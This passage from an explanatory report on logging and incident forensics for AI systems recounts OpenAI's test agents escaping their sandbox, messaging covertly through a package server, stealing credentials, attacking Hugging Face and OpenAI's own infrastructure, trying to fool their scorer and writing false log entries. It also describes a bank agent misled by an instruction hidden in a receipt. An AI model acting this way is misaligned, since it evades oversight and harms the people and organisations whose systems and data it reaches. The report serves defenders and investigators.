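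The two cases differ only in the order of the bank agent's actions. The agent is supposed to take all of these actions, and the merchant is a party to the dispute in both cases. In the ordinary case, the agent wrote its email before it had seen the receipt or the payments, so it could not have been following the merchant's instruction or including the customer's history. In the other case, it had already seen them, so it could have followed the instruction and included the history in the email.

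The bank's three logs show different parts of this:

- The input log contains the hidden instruction, provided it stores the text exactly as the model received it. An employee who opens the receipt on a screen may not see the instruction at all.
- The output log contains the decision and the reply to the customer, which are both normal.
- The tool-call log contains the order of events. If it also keeps the arguments of each call, it contains the text of the email.

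The bank could write a rule that fires whenever the agent reads an outsider's text, then reads private data, and then sends a message outside the bank. Many honest disputes follow this order, because customers often attach a receipt to their complaint and the agent still needs to ask the merchant a question. If the agent handles 2,000 disputes a day and 15% follow this order, the rule fires 300 times a day. Requiring the email to also mention a payment other than the disputed one would remove most of these alerts. Checking this requires the text of the email, which standard telemetry tools leave out by default.

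The alert comes in time if software applies the rule before the agent's email leaves. The software can then hold the message for an employee to read, and the merchant gets nothing. If the SIEM applies the rule to the logs five minutes later, the merchant already has one customer's payment history. The bank can still limit the damage by searching the input log for the receipt's hash to find other disputes with the same file. That search fails if the merchant produces a new receipt for every customer, so the investigator should also look for every dispute that involves the same merchant and has the same order of events.

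## What the records showed in the OpenAI and Hugging Face intrusion of July 2026

Hundreds of agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 while OpenAI was testing them. Unlike the bank's agent, which a dishonest merchant had misled, these agents were not misled by any outsider. Both companies' systems recorded the attack as it happened, and some OpenAI staff had seen similar behaviour more than six weeks earlier.

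The test was ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks that measure whether an agent can find and exploit software vulnerabilities. To measure the models' full ability, OpenAI ran them without the safeguards that its customers' models have. Each agent worked in a sandbox, a closed environment with no direct internet access. The agents could download software packages from a shared internal server running Artifactory. They used this server to leave one another notes and, later, to reach the internet.

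### What OpenAI's staff saw and decided

The dates below come from the technical report that OpenAI published in August 2026. All times in this section are in UTC.

| Date | Signal | Who saw it | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 May | Agents exchange messages through the package server and reach the internet without permission | An internal team | OpenAI reports none |
| 27 June | Alert: a port sweep inside the research network | On-call responders | The evaluation continues |
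| 5 July | Alert: the package server has stopped working | Incident responders | They rebuild the server, and evaluations resume on 7 July |
| 19 July | Alert: unusual calls to the identity system | Incident responders | They begin stopping the evaluations that day |
| 20 July | Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored | Incident responders | They contact Hugging Face and discover the link |

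The first note on the server dates from 12 May, when an agent asked whether anyone had a file missing from its task. By 26 May other agents had found a way to make the server fetch outside web pages for them. Around that time a team noticed the messages and the forbidden internet access.

Leaving the behaviour alone may have had a lasting effect. According to Willison's (2026) chronology, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, which is based on OpenAI's talk at the Black Hat security conference, OpenAI started training a "highly persistent" new model on 11 June. The model had access to the same server and the notes on it, and later drove most of the attack. If somebody had closed the message board in the two weeks after 26 May, the model would have had less opportunity to learn to use one.

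The alert on 27 June, which flagged a port sweep (an attempt to contact many machines to see which respond), gave staff the most information. The responders traced the sweep to an ExploitGym run and worked out that the agents were using the package server both as a message board and as a route through the network. Even so, the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run.

OpenAI does not explain this advice. One possible reason is that ExploitGym is supposed to produce attacks, so hostile activity from its agents looked normal. A baseline for such a test has to include the target, to distinguish an expected attack on the program in an agent's task from a sweep of the research network.

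The responders also seem to have missed a more serious breach. Agents had obtained administrator rights on the package server at 20:15 the evening before, and had created two accounts of their own by 20:37. Staff found evidence of this only in July. The agents' first confirmed use of these rights to run their own code on the server was at 04:55 on 29 June, so stopping the run on 27 June would have prevented it.

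Staff discovered the takeover while investigating an outage. The agents had used the server so heavily that it failed late on 4 July, and an alert followed the next day. Nine days after the agents had become administrators, responders found an unauthorised account, repositories and added code. They took the server offline, kept a copy of its storage, cancelled the agents' credentials and had a rebuilt server running within five and a half hours of opening the incident.

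The repair dealt with the vulnerability but left the agents' behaviour unexamined. OpenAI admits that the message board and its significance "were not apparent to leaders responsible for incident detection and response", although a team had seen the board in May and on-call staff had described it on 27 June. According to Willison, the clean-up included deleting the agents' messages. No SIEM could have connected these observations if they existed only in the memories and notes of different teams.

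The rebuilt server's log contained one more warning. At 12:56 on 6 July, the server refused three attempts to reach outside addresses through it. The refusals suggested that the repair was working, but also that something was still trying to get out. Evaluations resumed the next day, and at 00:06 on 8 July agents reached the internet by another route. OpenAI reports no further alert until 19 July.

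### A curve that nobody was drawing

After the incident, OpenAI used models to review the records of millions of past training and evaluation runs, including the agents' chain of thought (the reasoning a model writes before it acts). One aim was to measure how often agents probed infrastructure outside their task. OpenAI found that this rate had risen during one of the training runs that produced the model behind the attack.

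The usual training metrics would not have raised concern, because some of this behaviour earned a reward and would look like progress on a graph of average reward. In one task, an agent had to recreate a program by sending it inputs and studying the outputs. The agent instead found a way to read the hidden program and copied it, and the training system rewarded the correct answer.

OpenAI could have plotted the probing curve during training by reading a sample of the transcripts, which already existed. For example, if the rate rose from one transcript in 1,000 to one in 100 (these figures are invented), a daily sample of 2,000 transcripts would contain about two cases at first and about 20 later, a difference too large to attribute to chance.

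The records made the training run observable afterwards, but to monitor probing during the run, somebody would have had to decide in advance to count it. The sighting on 26 May was a good reason to do so. At the time, OpenAI mainly monitored the chains of thought of models its staff used for coding, and monitored research runs less.

According to the same review, the overall rate of unauthorised communication between agents stayed roughly constant during training, while serious cases, such as agents sharing data they should not have had, rose sharply. A graph of the overall rate alone would not have shown that rise.

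The second measurement concerns the tasks. No model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and some were probably impossible. These 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one:

(0.93 / 198) / (0.07 / 700) ≈ 47

Grouping the agents' activity by task would have pointed to broken tasks as a cause, much as grouping payments by merchant code points to a poisoned upload.

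### A weekend at Hugging Face

On 10 July an agent found 14 working Hugging Face user credentials in a public dataset and posted them on the board. At 04:38 on Saturday 11 July, a Hugging Face production server first returned confidential settings to the agents. They ran their first command on such a server at 16:07, and in under 13 hours they had administrator-level access to several groups of machines. Hugging Face cut off their access on Monday 13 July.

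Hugging Face published its technical timeline of the intrusion, *Anatomy of a Frontier Lab Agent Intrusion* (2026), on 27 July. The company's accompanying replay counts 17,613 recovered actions in about 6,280 clusters, from 02:28 on 9 July to 14:14 on 13 July. The daily figures appear in *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, a summary by the IT services company noze.

| Day | Actions | Main activity |
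|---|---|---|
| Thursday 9 July | 3,779 | Leaving OpenAI's sandbox and setting up an outside base |
| Friday 10 July | 1,135 | Reconnaissance |
| Saturday 11 July | 7,677 | Breaking in and spreading between systems |
| Sunday 12 July | 3,892 | Exploring the internal network with stolen credentials |
| Monday 13 July | 1,130 | Copying data out and cleaning up |

Hugging Face could not have watched all of the agents' actions live. *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) reprints the company's explanation that it reconstructed the actions by matching its own platform logs with the agents' logs, which it retrieved from an outside sandbox while fighting off the intrusion. About 28% of the actions took place in the first two days, before the agents had entered Hugging Face's production servers.

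The two companies' records also disagree in places. In noze's summary, the agents were running commands with full privileges on the outside sandbox by 04:01 on 9 July. OpenAI's table puts their first command there at 08:30 and full privileges at 11:34. Each company dated the event from the traces it had, so the event may have begun before the earliest confirmed time.

Fortune (2026) reported that most of the recovered actions failed. Hugging Face described the successful path as "hidden inside the noise generated by the thousands of failed ones" (quoted in Constellation Research's *Hugging Face OpenAI attack postmortem points to lack of AI agent visibility*). According to SANS, a security training organisation, the reconnaissance consisted of low-confidence probes, each too weak to be passed on to a person.

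Weak signals can add up. Under the risk formula from Canale's experiments, a probe with a weight of 0.05 would never cause an alert alone, but 20 in quick succession raise the risk to 1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64, and 45 raise it to 0.90. On Saturday the agents averaged 320 actions an hour. It is hard to decide what to score. Hugging Face found that the actions came from many short-lived sandboxes, so a separate score for each sandbox might have stayed low. A score for each stolen credential or malicious dataset would have risen faster.

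Accounts differ on where Hugging Face's detection broke down. According to noze, several security layers, including the SIEM, produced signals, but the alerts were given too low a severity and nobody put them together in time. TechTrenches' *The Guardrail Is Now Part of the Attack*, a blog post, says the software correlated the signals correctly but did not alert the on-call team. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), written within days of the attack, says language models that triage the company's security telemetry surfaced the attack, specifically through the correlation of their signals.

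All three accounts are consistent with the signals having been correlated late, or at too low a severity to wake anyone. The company's remedy supports this reading, since a high-severity signal now pages a responder within minutes on "any day of the week". Language-model triage did find the attack, but the agents had been obtaining confidential data for up to 57 hours before they were cut off. OpenAI's three alerts also came at weekends, when training and test jobs keep running but an on-call responder has fewer colleagues to consult.

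### Reading 17,613 actions

Once the agents were out, Hugging Face had to identify and replace the credentials they had seen. A plain search of the logs found only a quarter of the exposed secrets, because the agents had encoded much of what they sent. The key to the encoding was in the agents' own logs, according to Intelliway's *An AI agent breached Hugging Face* (2026), and the company used it to find the other three quarters. A team that trusted the first search would have left those secrets unreplaced.

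Hugging Face used language-model agents to analyze more than 17,000 logged events in hours, work it would normally expect to take days. It had first tried commercial models through their providers' interfaces, but the providers' safety filters blocked the requests, which were full of real attack commands. It then switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight Chinese model, and ran it on its own machines, so the analysis did not send the stolen credentials in the logs outside the company.

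The records also helped establish what the agents had not done. According to noze, network logs ruled out bulk copying of an internal database that the agents had read, and the hashes of published software packages matched the expected values. Without these records, Hugging Face might have had to treat every package as suspect.

The agents' motive was harder to establish. Hugging Face inferred from the agents' actions that they wanted to steal the test's solutions. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) drew on better evidence. The three researchers, from the AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI with about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' reasoning. They found that roughly 1,200 agents had sent more than 70,000 messages and files on the board, and that about 700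 agents had joined the attack. They thought the agents mainly wanted to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it, and that stealing answers was secondary.

Such transcripts also have weaknesses. Wijk and colleagues had to leave much of the reading to AI agents, which they say are often unreliable. They also found small false entries, made by the agents, in about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated. OpenAI says that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors ultimately see.

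### Two investigations of one attack

Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July without knowing whose model was responsible. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked whether its own data was affected. The agents had posted stolen Hugging Face production credentials on the board at 05:04 on 11 July, so OpenAI's package server had already held them for six days. Searching the server for Hugging Face's name would probably have revealed the connection, but OpenAI was checking whether it was a victim and had no apparent reason to look for the attacker in its own test environment.

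The alert that changed this came at 12:03 on 19 July and concerned a different attack, on OpenAI's own infrastructure.

| Time on 19 July | Event | Time since the alert |
|---|---|---|
| 12:03 | Alert on unusual identity calls linked to the package server | |
| 14:43 | Agents have read 956 stored secrets | 2 h 40 min |
| 15:59 | Agents take full control of an underlying machine | 3 h 56 min |
| 17:37 | Responders begin stopping the ExploitGym runs | 5 h 34 min |

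The alert came early enough to prevent the two events that followed it, but the response came too late. The 956 secrets included credentials for the sensors of OpenAI's security monitoring tool, so the delay put the monitoring itself at risk.

On 20 July responders found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored with another company, and asked Hugging Face to revoke them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of the credentials during its own investigation, and had also found the name of OpenAI's package server and the same outside storage account. The credentials, server name and storage account linked the two sets of records nine days after the breach and four days after Hugging Face's public disclosure.

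### Would the new monitoring have caught it?

OpenAI has since extended its monitoring of chains of thought. It estimates that the new system would have paged the security team "more than a day before models breached Hugging Face systems".

A monitor could plausibly have flagged the agents in time. They reached the internet 76 hours before a Hugging Face server first disclosed data to them, and began using the rebuilt server as a message board about 60 hours before the disclosure. They discussed this openly in their reasoning. Wijk and colleagues quote one that reacted to the board with "OH MY GOD!", and more than 50 agents joined within a few hours. If the chances were independent, a monitor with only a 5% chance of flagging each of 50 agents would have had a 1 − 0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 92% chance of flagging at least one.

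The estimate is much weaker evidence about future incidents, because OpenAI made it after studying this attack and acknowledges that hindsight improved its ability to find this type of behaviour. Engineers who know what an attack looked like can usually build a detector for it. Canale's best method also did far worse on attacks written after its rules had been tuned.

OpenAI also gives no false-alarm rate. Wijk and colleagues put the number of agents in these experiments in the tens of thousands. Suppose there were 30,000 agents and 1,200 of them used the board. A monitor that flags 90% of those and 1% of the rest would produce 1,080 real alerts and 288 false ones, so 79% would be real. In a later week with 30,000 agents, none of which used the board, the same monitor would produce 300 alerts, all false. Reviewing them at 30 minutes each would take 150 hours of staff time.

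The same limits apply to a related result. In preliminary experiments, OpenAI found that the reviewing model it offers to customers, which checks risky actions before an agent takes them, would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run it tested from the incident. A fairer test of either system would keep its settings fixed, run it on months of ordinary records and on unfamiliar attacks, and have reviewers judge the alerts without knowing the source of each one.

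The estimate also depends on staff acting when they are paged. OpenAI's staff received an alert two weeks before the breach, understood where it came from and let the run continue.

### Changes after the incident

Under its new rules, OpenAI aims to notify security and research staff within 30 minutes after a chain-of-thought monitor flags something concerning. The most severe alerts page staff at any hour. If the teams cannot establish within another 30 minutes that the flag is a false positive, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

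The new rule would require staff to have a reason to continue the run, whereas on 27 June they apparently needed a reason to stop it. Knowing the cause would not be enough, because the port sweep was real. On 19 July, a pause within an hour of the alert would have come 1 hour and 40 minutes before the agents had read the 956 secrets. But that alert came from a different monitoring tool, so OpenAI would have to apply the same deadlines to it.

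OpenAI is also introducing a common baseline of monitoring for all its research environments, covering identities, networks and the systems that control the machines. It is installing more sensors on the machines to detect programs that gain extra privileges, and it is adding tripwires. SANS recommends tripwires too, arguing that agents can't easily tell fake credentials from real ones. Tripwires suit this case well because the agents collected credentials wherever they found them and tested whether they worked.

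When OpenAI published its report, it was still developing parts of the plan: a tool to halt all evaluations of a given type, and a way to end a run automatically if nobody answers a page. In October 2026, METR reported that outside testers had found gaps in OpenAI's monitoring of its internal agents. OpenAI now monitors every reinforcement-learning run (training by reward) and every evaluation of models at least as capable as its GPT-6 Astra.

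The records may also become evidence in court. California has filed a lawsuit. *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (Sabin, 2026) reported that Alabama's attorney general had subpoenaed OpenAI and that other states' attorneys general had asked the company to preserve internal documents.

### Where each step failed

The table shows how well recording, detection, correlation and response worked at each step of the incident.

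| Step | Recording | Detection | Correlation | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 26 May, messages and internet access | Worked | Worked, through staff | Failed: leaders did not learn what it meant | Failed: no reported action |
| Rise in probing during training | Worked | Failed: nobody was counting | Not reached | Not reached |
| 27 June, port sweep | Worked | Worked | Partly: staff found the cause but missed the takeover | Failed: the run continued |
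| 5 July, outage | Worked | Nine days late | Failed: nobody connected it with the earlier sightings | Partly: staff repaired the server and resumed the tests |
| 8 to 10 July, agents online again | Worked | Failed: no reported alert | Not reached | Not reached |
| 11 to 13 July, Hugging Face | Mostly: the company also needed the agents' own logs | Worked in several layers | Too late | Too late: the severity was too low |
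| 19 and 20 July, OpenAI's infrastructure | Worked | Worked, for the second attack | Took a day | Slow: over five hours |

Recording was the strongest of the four. Better detection would have helped during training and after 8 July, but staff didn't need new telemetry to act on the earliest and easiest chances to prevent the breach. They could have stopped the run on 27 June, or kept the evaluations off on 7 July until they understood why agents were leaving one another messages.

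This judgement also relies on hindsight, since the responders on 27 June did not know what would happen on 11 July. Whether their advice was unreasonable depends partly on how many similar alerts from security tests had turned out to be harmless, which OpenAI does not report. The decision on 7 July is harder to defend, because by then responders had found that agents from these tests had taken over a server.

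## Protecting the logs: tampering, leaks and retention

An intruder who controls a machine can usually change or delete anything stored on it, including logs, and OpenAI's agents had read credentials for the company's own monitoring tool. Investigators therefore need a way to check that a record hasn't changed since the machine wrote it. They also have to protect logs from theft, because a log detailed enough to explain an attack contains customers' messages, personal data and sometimes passwords.

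### A chain of three entries

The simplest tamper-evident log is a hash chain, in which software calculates each entry's hash from that entry's text and the previous entry's hash. Suppose an intruder uses account an-36 to copy the bank's fraud model, then changes the second of three entries to make it look as if the account only viewed the model's description. The hashes below are invented and shortened.

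| Entry | What the software hashes | Original hash | Hash after the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 02:10, an-36 logs in | Entry 1 | 3fa2 | 3fa2 |
| 02:16, an-36 copies version 14 | Entry 2 and the hash of entry 1 | b81c | 70d5 |
| 02:20, an-36 logs out | Entry 3 and the hash of entry 2 | 14e9 | c26b |

If the intruder changes only the text of the second entry, anyone who recalculates its hash gets 70d5 instead of the stored b81c. The intruder can hide this by replacing the second and third hashes too, since calculating them requires no secret. The bank must therefore send the latest hash to a machine the intruder doesn't control. If that machine holds the original third hash, 14e9, the rewritten chain won't match it. But if the bank sends a hash only once an hour, an intruder can still rewrite anything logged since the last one was sent.

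Bruce Schneier and John Kelsey narrowed this gap in *Secure Audit Logs to Support Computer Forensics* (1999). In their scheme, the logging machine shares a secret key with a trusted machine elsewhere and replaces the key after every entry:

1. The machine seals entry 1 with key 1, by calculating a hash that nobody can produce without the key.
2. It hashes key 1 to get key 2, then erases key 1.
3. It seals entry 2 with key 2, hashes key 2 to get key 3, and erases key 2.

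An intruder who breaks in at this point finds only key 3. Hashing it repeatedly gives key 4 and all later keys, but nobody can run a hash backwards to recover key 2, so the intruder cannot forge a seal for a changed entry 2. Cryptographers call this property forward security. The trusted machine still has key 1, so it can recreate the whole series of keys and check every seal. Schneier and Kelsey also derive encryption keys from the series, which keeps the intruder from reading the earlier entries. These protections fail if the logging machine doesn't erase its old keys, or if a forgotten backup contains key 1.

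### One entry among a million

Long hash chains are slow to check. To prove to an auditor that the first of a million entries is unchanged, the bank would have to supply a hash for every later entry, which comes to 32 MB at 32 bytes per hash.

Crosby and Wallach (2009), in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, used a Merkle tree instead. The software hashes every entry, combines the hashes in pairs, hashes each pair, and repeats this until a single hash remains, called the root. For four entries A, B, C and D:

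root = H( H(H(A), H(B)), H(H(C), H(D)) )

To prove that C is in the log, the bank supplies C, the hash of D and the combined hash of A and B. The auditor calculates the root from these and compares it with the root the bank sent earlier. Doubling the log adds one hash to the proof. A million is just under 2²⁰, so a proof for a million entries needs 20 hashes of 32 bytes each, or 640 bytes. On a log of 80 million events, Crosby and Wallach's prototype returned a 3 KB proof, whereas a hash chain might have needed 800 MB.

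The bank can also use the tree to prove that today's log contains yesterday's unchanged, with new entries only at the end. It could send an outside auditor one root every night without disclosing any payments. If it has several auditors, they should compare roots, since a dishonest operator could show them different versions of the log.

### False entries, missing entries and silence

Chains, seals and trees reveal changes to an entry after the software has written it, but not whether the entry was true. A hash chain would have preserved the false step sizes that former colleagues allege at ByteDance, and the false entries that OpenAI's agents made in some of their transcripts. A chain also can't reveal an event that no software logged.

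An independent record, such as the storage system's count of training files, can expose false log entries. To protect entries from deletion, an organization can send them within seconds to a separate machine with separate passwords. Many storage services also offer write-once retention, which prevents anyone, including an administrator, from altering or deleting a file before a set date. The drawback is that a password logged by mistake can't be removed before then either.

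An intruder who can't change old log entries may still be able to stop new ones, so staff need an alarm that fires when entries stop arriving. How soon it can fire depends on how often the server normally writes. If a server writes 600 entries an hour at random moments, it averages 50 every five minutes, and the chance of none in that time is e⁻⁵⁰, which is practically zero. For a server that writes six an hour, the chance is 61%. Engineers can make that server send a "still running" message every minute, so that five minutes without one justifies paging an engineer. Crashes and network faults also stop entries, so the alarm means only that staff can no longer see what the machine is doing.

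### Records of what agents did

*Right to History* (2026) applies these methods to AI agents. It describes PunkGo, software that records an agent's actions on a person's own computer in a Merkle tree. With 10,000 entries, a proof took 448 bytes, or 14 hashes. The median delay per action was under 1.3 milliseconds, far less than a language model needs to choose the action. However, an action that bypasses the software would leave no entry.

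Whoever hosts an agent also controls its log and could invent the model's answers. *VET Your Agent* (2025) describes how to collect cryptographic evidence that an answer came from a particular web service, with the help of a party that the host doesn't control. For services that require a login, this typically took less than three times as long as an ordinary call. The bank could use such evidence to show a court what an outside model told its disputes agent, but not why the agent then acted as it did.

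### Chats and keys in stolen logs

Protecting logs against tampering does not stop a thief from reading them if they are unencrypted. On 29 January 2025 the security company Wiz reported that it had found a DeepSeek database open to the internet without a password. The database held more than a million log entries going back to 6 January, including users' chats and secret keys. Outsiders could have taken control of the database and altered the records as well as read them. DeepSeek closed off access after Wiz told it about the exposure.

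In October 2026 intruders twice stole data from Fireworks, a company that runs AI models for more than 10,000 customers. *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches* (Greig, 2026) reports that on 6 October Fireworks discovered the first breach, in which a financially motivated group took billing information and secrets such as access keys. The second began on 23 October at a cloud company that hosted Fireworks's development machines. The next day the intruders reached those machines and ran what Fireworks calls "an unauthorized workload", which exposed more customer data. Fireworks has not explained what this workload, or job, did or how long it ran. Comparing running jobs with the scheduler's records is one way to notice a job that no employee started.

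One of the customers was Notion, which makes software for notes and shared documents. *Notion-AI-Chats beim Fireworks-Angriff erbeutet* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that Notion's contract required Fireworks to keep no data. Notion then found that "data was retained from the Fireworks endpoints that we used". The thieves obtained chat transcripts from fewer than 1% of Notion's workspaces. Most of the transcripts could not be attributed to anyone, according to *Notion Customer Data Compromised in Fireworks AI Hack* (Arghire, 2026). This protects users, because a thief may not know whose chat it is, but it also makes them harder to warn.

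On 6 November, 13 days after intruders reached the development machines, Notion learned that they might have accessed its customers' data. On 17 November, *Notion Breach Fallout* (Gonzales, 2026) reported that the exposed data also included access keys for other companies' services. Thieves can profit from such keys immediately. Greig cites the security company Mandiant, which has seen thieves run up more than $100,000 in a day on a victim's AI account.

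NEAR AI's *Security Incident Report* (2026) describes a smaller case, in which an intruder got in through a flaw in SGLang, an open-source program for running language models. Logs exposed two customers' access keys, and the intruder also took the chat history, settings and logs of 18 agents on an older system. On 8 November the intruder could also have watched requests passing through one server, including those in the company's confidential mode.

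NEAR AI could have logged a short hash of each access key instead of the full key and still known which customer had sent a request. Access keys are long and random, so nobody can guess one from its hash.

### Two million baited prompts

Companies like Notion cannot directly see what a supplier stores. HD Moore, chief research officer of the security company Dragos, describes an indirect way to check in *Three breaches, endless leaks* (2026). He sent about two million prompts to AI services, each containing a unique web link and fake credentials. Each planted secret appeared in only one prompt, so any use of it meant that a person or program had read that prompt or a copy of it. *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* (The Hacker News, 2026) gives the fullest account of what happened between July and November.

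| What Dragos observed | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Somebody obtained about 200 fake keys, each sent once to the same provider in a few short periods in late October | An intruder was copying every request in those periods |
| A single rented server used secrets from two providers | One intruder had breached both |
| A person on a home connection in France tried passwords from two prompts | A seller on a marketplace for AI services was logging customers' requests and reading them |
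| Software opened the links in more than half of the prompts to one Chinese laboratory's models | The laboratory's systems were extracting links from requests |
| Six devices in Beijing and Shanghai opened a link 24 days after Dragos sent it | Somebody had kept the link or the whole prompt |

Dragos concluded that intruders had breached three providers, the first in mid-July. None of the three knew until the researchers told them. In the largest breach, the stolen requests included some that the provider had rejected before any model ran, so the intruder was probably copying traffic where it entered the system. Some stolen requests carried the setting for zero data retention, under which the provider promises not to store prompts or answers after processing them. This doesn't protect against an intruder who copies each request on arrival.

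As with any tripwire, a lack of alarms would not have cleared a provider, and it takes many prompts to find a small leak. If one request in 1,000 leaks at random and the thief tries every key, a customer has to send about 3,000 baited prompts for a 95% chance of at least one alarm:

1 − 0.999³⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95

Dragos did not name the Chinese laboratory in its report, but later identified it as MiniMax, according to The News International's *MiniMax data exposure warning* (2026), which cites Reuters. MiniMax said that its security monitoring had extracted links from some requests, stored them in security logs and automatically opened some of them. *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026), a community news summary, reports that MiniMax's systems opened the links in about two-thirds of the requests that Dragos had marked for no data collection or zero retention.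 MiniMax acknowledged that zero-retention requests were among those affected.

Security software often opens links to check for malicious pages, so the explanation is plausible. If it is correct, a security log was itself the leak. It is harder to judge whether anything else leaked. MiniMax says it recorded only links and internet addresses, and found no other content disclosed in the requests it checked. OpenRouter, a service that passes customers' requests to many AI providers, warned users by email that outsiders might have read both their prompts and the answers. 송 (2026), in *OpenRouter, 미니맥스 프롬프트를 제3자가 읽은 정황에 ZDR 표시 뗐다*, reports that somebody opened the test links 40 to 130 hours after Dragos sent them. An automatic check would more likely happen within seconds, though a delayed scan could also explain the gap.

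MiniMax has since deleted the links from its security logs. The deletion protects the customers who sent them, but it may also have removed the best evidence for checking the company's account of events. MiniMax could have reduced this conflict by giving a sealed copy to an outside investigator before deleting its own.

OpenRouter's *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026) announced that the company had removed three providers and notified all customers who might be affected. The company also withdrew zero-retention status from 125 endpoints, the addresses through which providers offer particular models. It withdrew some because the researchers had flagged their providers, and others as a precaution. OpenRouter is adapting Dragos's method to test providers continuously, and is tracing network paths to find requests that providers forward to someone else. The research revealed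 no breach of OpenRouter itself.

A provider can also leak prompts that it saved for testing. Together AI, which runs other companies' models, had stored samples of customers' requests from June and July in a private repository. Faisal (2026) reports in *Together AI Says Its Own Coding Agent Leaked Customer Prompts* that one of the company's AI agents accidentally published a credential for the repository, and an intruder downloaded the samples. The samples included five decoy credentials that security researchers had planted. A rule that covers only systems labelled as logs would not have applied to these samples, because they were not an official log.

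### How long to keep a log

Keeping logs for longer nearly always helps an investigator. OpenAI's agents left their first note on the package server on 12 May 2026, and the alert that stopped them came 68 days later, on 19 July. Logs kept for only 30 days would have reached back to 19 June, so they would have included the port sweep of 27 June but not the first note or the forbidden internet access of 26 May. Poisoned data can go unnoticed for even longer.

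Keeping logs only briefly also hides patterns that appear only across accounts and weeks, as in a distillation campaign. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) acknowledges that the company's older safety systems for zero-retention customers judged each interaction alone, although some harmful intentions become clear only when several interactions are viewed together. In June 2026 Anthropic decided to require business customers who want to use Fable 5 and Mythos 5 to accept 30 days of data storage, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026).

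The argument for keeping logs only briefly is that a thief can't steal deleted records. The bank handles nearly three million payments a day, so a thief who copies its log once gets records of about 90 million payments if the bank keeps 30 days, and about 540 million if it keeps six months. Logs can also harm privacy without a break-in, because employees can read them out of curiosity. Customers may avoid asking a model about an illness or a lawsuit if they know that a stranger might read the question later.

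However, deleting logs protects only past requests. The intruders at NEAR AI and at the largest of Dragos's three breached providers could see requests as they arrived, so keeping no logs would not have hidden those requests. A provider without logs would also have struggled to work out which customers to warn. The argument for deletion is therefore strongest for old message content and much weaker for the short record of which account sent a request and when.

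"Zero retention" also has exceptions that customers may overlook. OpenRouter defines it as no routine storage of prompts or responses, except for suspected child sexual abuse material. Its separate Safety Retention category limits the reasons for keeping data but lets a provider store requests that no system has flagged. OpenRouter also does not delete its own activity logs at a customer's request, because it needs them for operations and compliance.

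### Keeping part of the record

Between full storage and none, the bank has several options, each of which removes something an investigator might want.

Redaction means deleting sensitive details, such as names and card numbers, before the software writes the log entry. Fixed patterns catch a 16-digit card number but may miss one that a customer spells out in words. Redaction can also destroy evidence. In the case of the dishonest merchant, the hidden instruction told the agent where to send the payment history, and a filter that removes email addresses would delete the destination.

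Hashing the card numbers in a log lets investigators tell when two entries involve the same card without seeing its number. An ordinary hash is unsafe because there are so few possible card numbers. In a 16-digit number, the first six digits can identify the bank and the last is a check digit, which leaves nine unknown digits, or a billion combinations. A single graphics processor can hash all of them in about a second and find the match. The bank can prevent this with a keyed hash, as long as it stores the key outside the log.

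Aggregate analysis shows patterns across conversations without revealing individual ones. Anthropic's Clio, which Tamkin and colleagues described in 2024, uses a language model to summarise each conversation without identifying details. Software groups similar summaries, the model describes each group, and the system drops groups with too few users or conversations. On nearly 20,000 invented conversations with known topics, Clio reconstructed the mix of topics with 94% accuracy. It also helped Anthropic find a network of automated accounts that were producing spam for search engines, although no single conversation broke the rules. Removing those accounts required a way to trace the group back to its members, so a system that supports enforcement cannot be fully anonymous. The minimum group size also hides rare events. If the bank set it at 50, a backdoor used for 20 payments a day would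 never appear in a daily summary.

Restricted access keeps the full text but controls who can read it. The bank could encrypt its logs, require two employees to approve each search, and record every search in a separate tamper-evident log. OpenAI goes further with Private Safety Processing, which it began testing with customers in August 2026. The customer stores the conversations, or OpenAI stores them encrypted with keys that only the customer holds. Software searches related interactions for misuse and sends any alert to the customer in full, but sends OpenAI only the alert's category and severity.

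This arrangement works well if the customer is honest and an outsider has stolen its key, because the customer can read the evidence and has good reason to act. If the customer is the attacker, OpenAI's staff cannot read the flagged messages and must judge from the signal alone unless the customer shares more. The customer might also delete the conversations. OpenAI could detect this by keeping the root of a Merkle tree built from them, which takes 32 bytes and contains no readable text. Campaigns spread over many customers are also a problem, and OpenAI's announcement doesn't explain how the software would connect conversations encrypted with different customers' keys.

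The table compares these choices for the receipt with the hidden instruction, assuming the bank discovers one copy and wants to find the other victims.

| What the bank kept | Can it find the same receipt in other disputes? | Can it find reworded versions? | Can it identify the customers? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full text | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Text without names or addresses | Usually | Usually, with less evidence | Only if the entry has a case number |
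| Keyed hashes | Yes | No | Only if the entry has a case number |
| Summaries of groups | No | Perhaps, if there were many | No |
| Encrypted full text | Yes, after approval | Yes, after approval | Yes, after approval |
| Nothing | No | No | No |

Encrypted text gives the investigator the most information, but it takes time to use, and a thief who also gets the keys can read all of it. The bank could reasonably keep encrypted full text for a few weeks, then keep only keyed hashes with case numbers, accounts and model versions for a year or more. It could exempt disputes under investigation from deletion. This plan is weakest against an attack that nobody notices until the text has been deleted, because the bank could then list exact copies of a known receipt but could not search for new wording.

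### What European law requires

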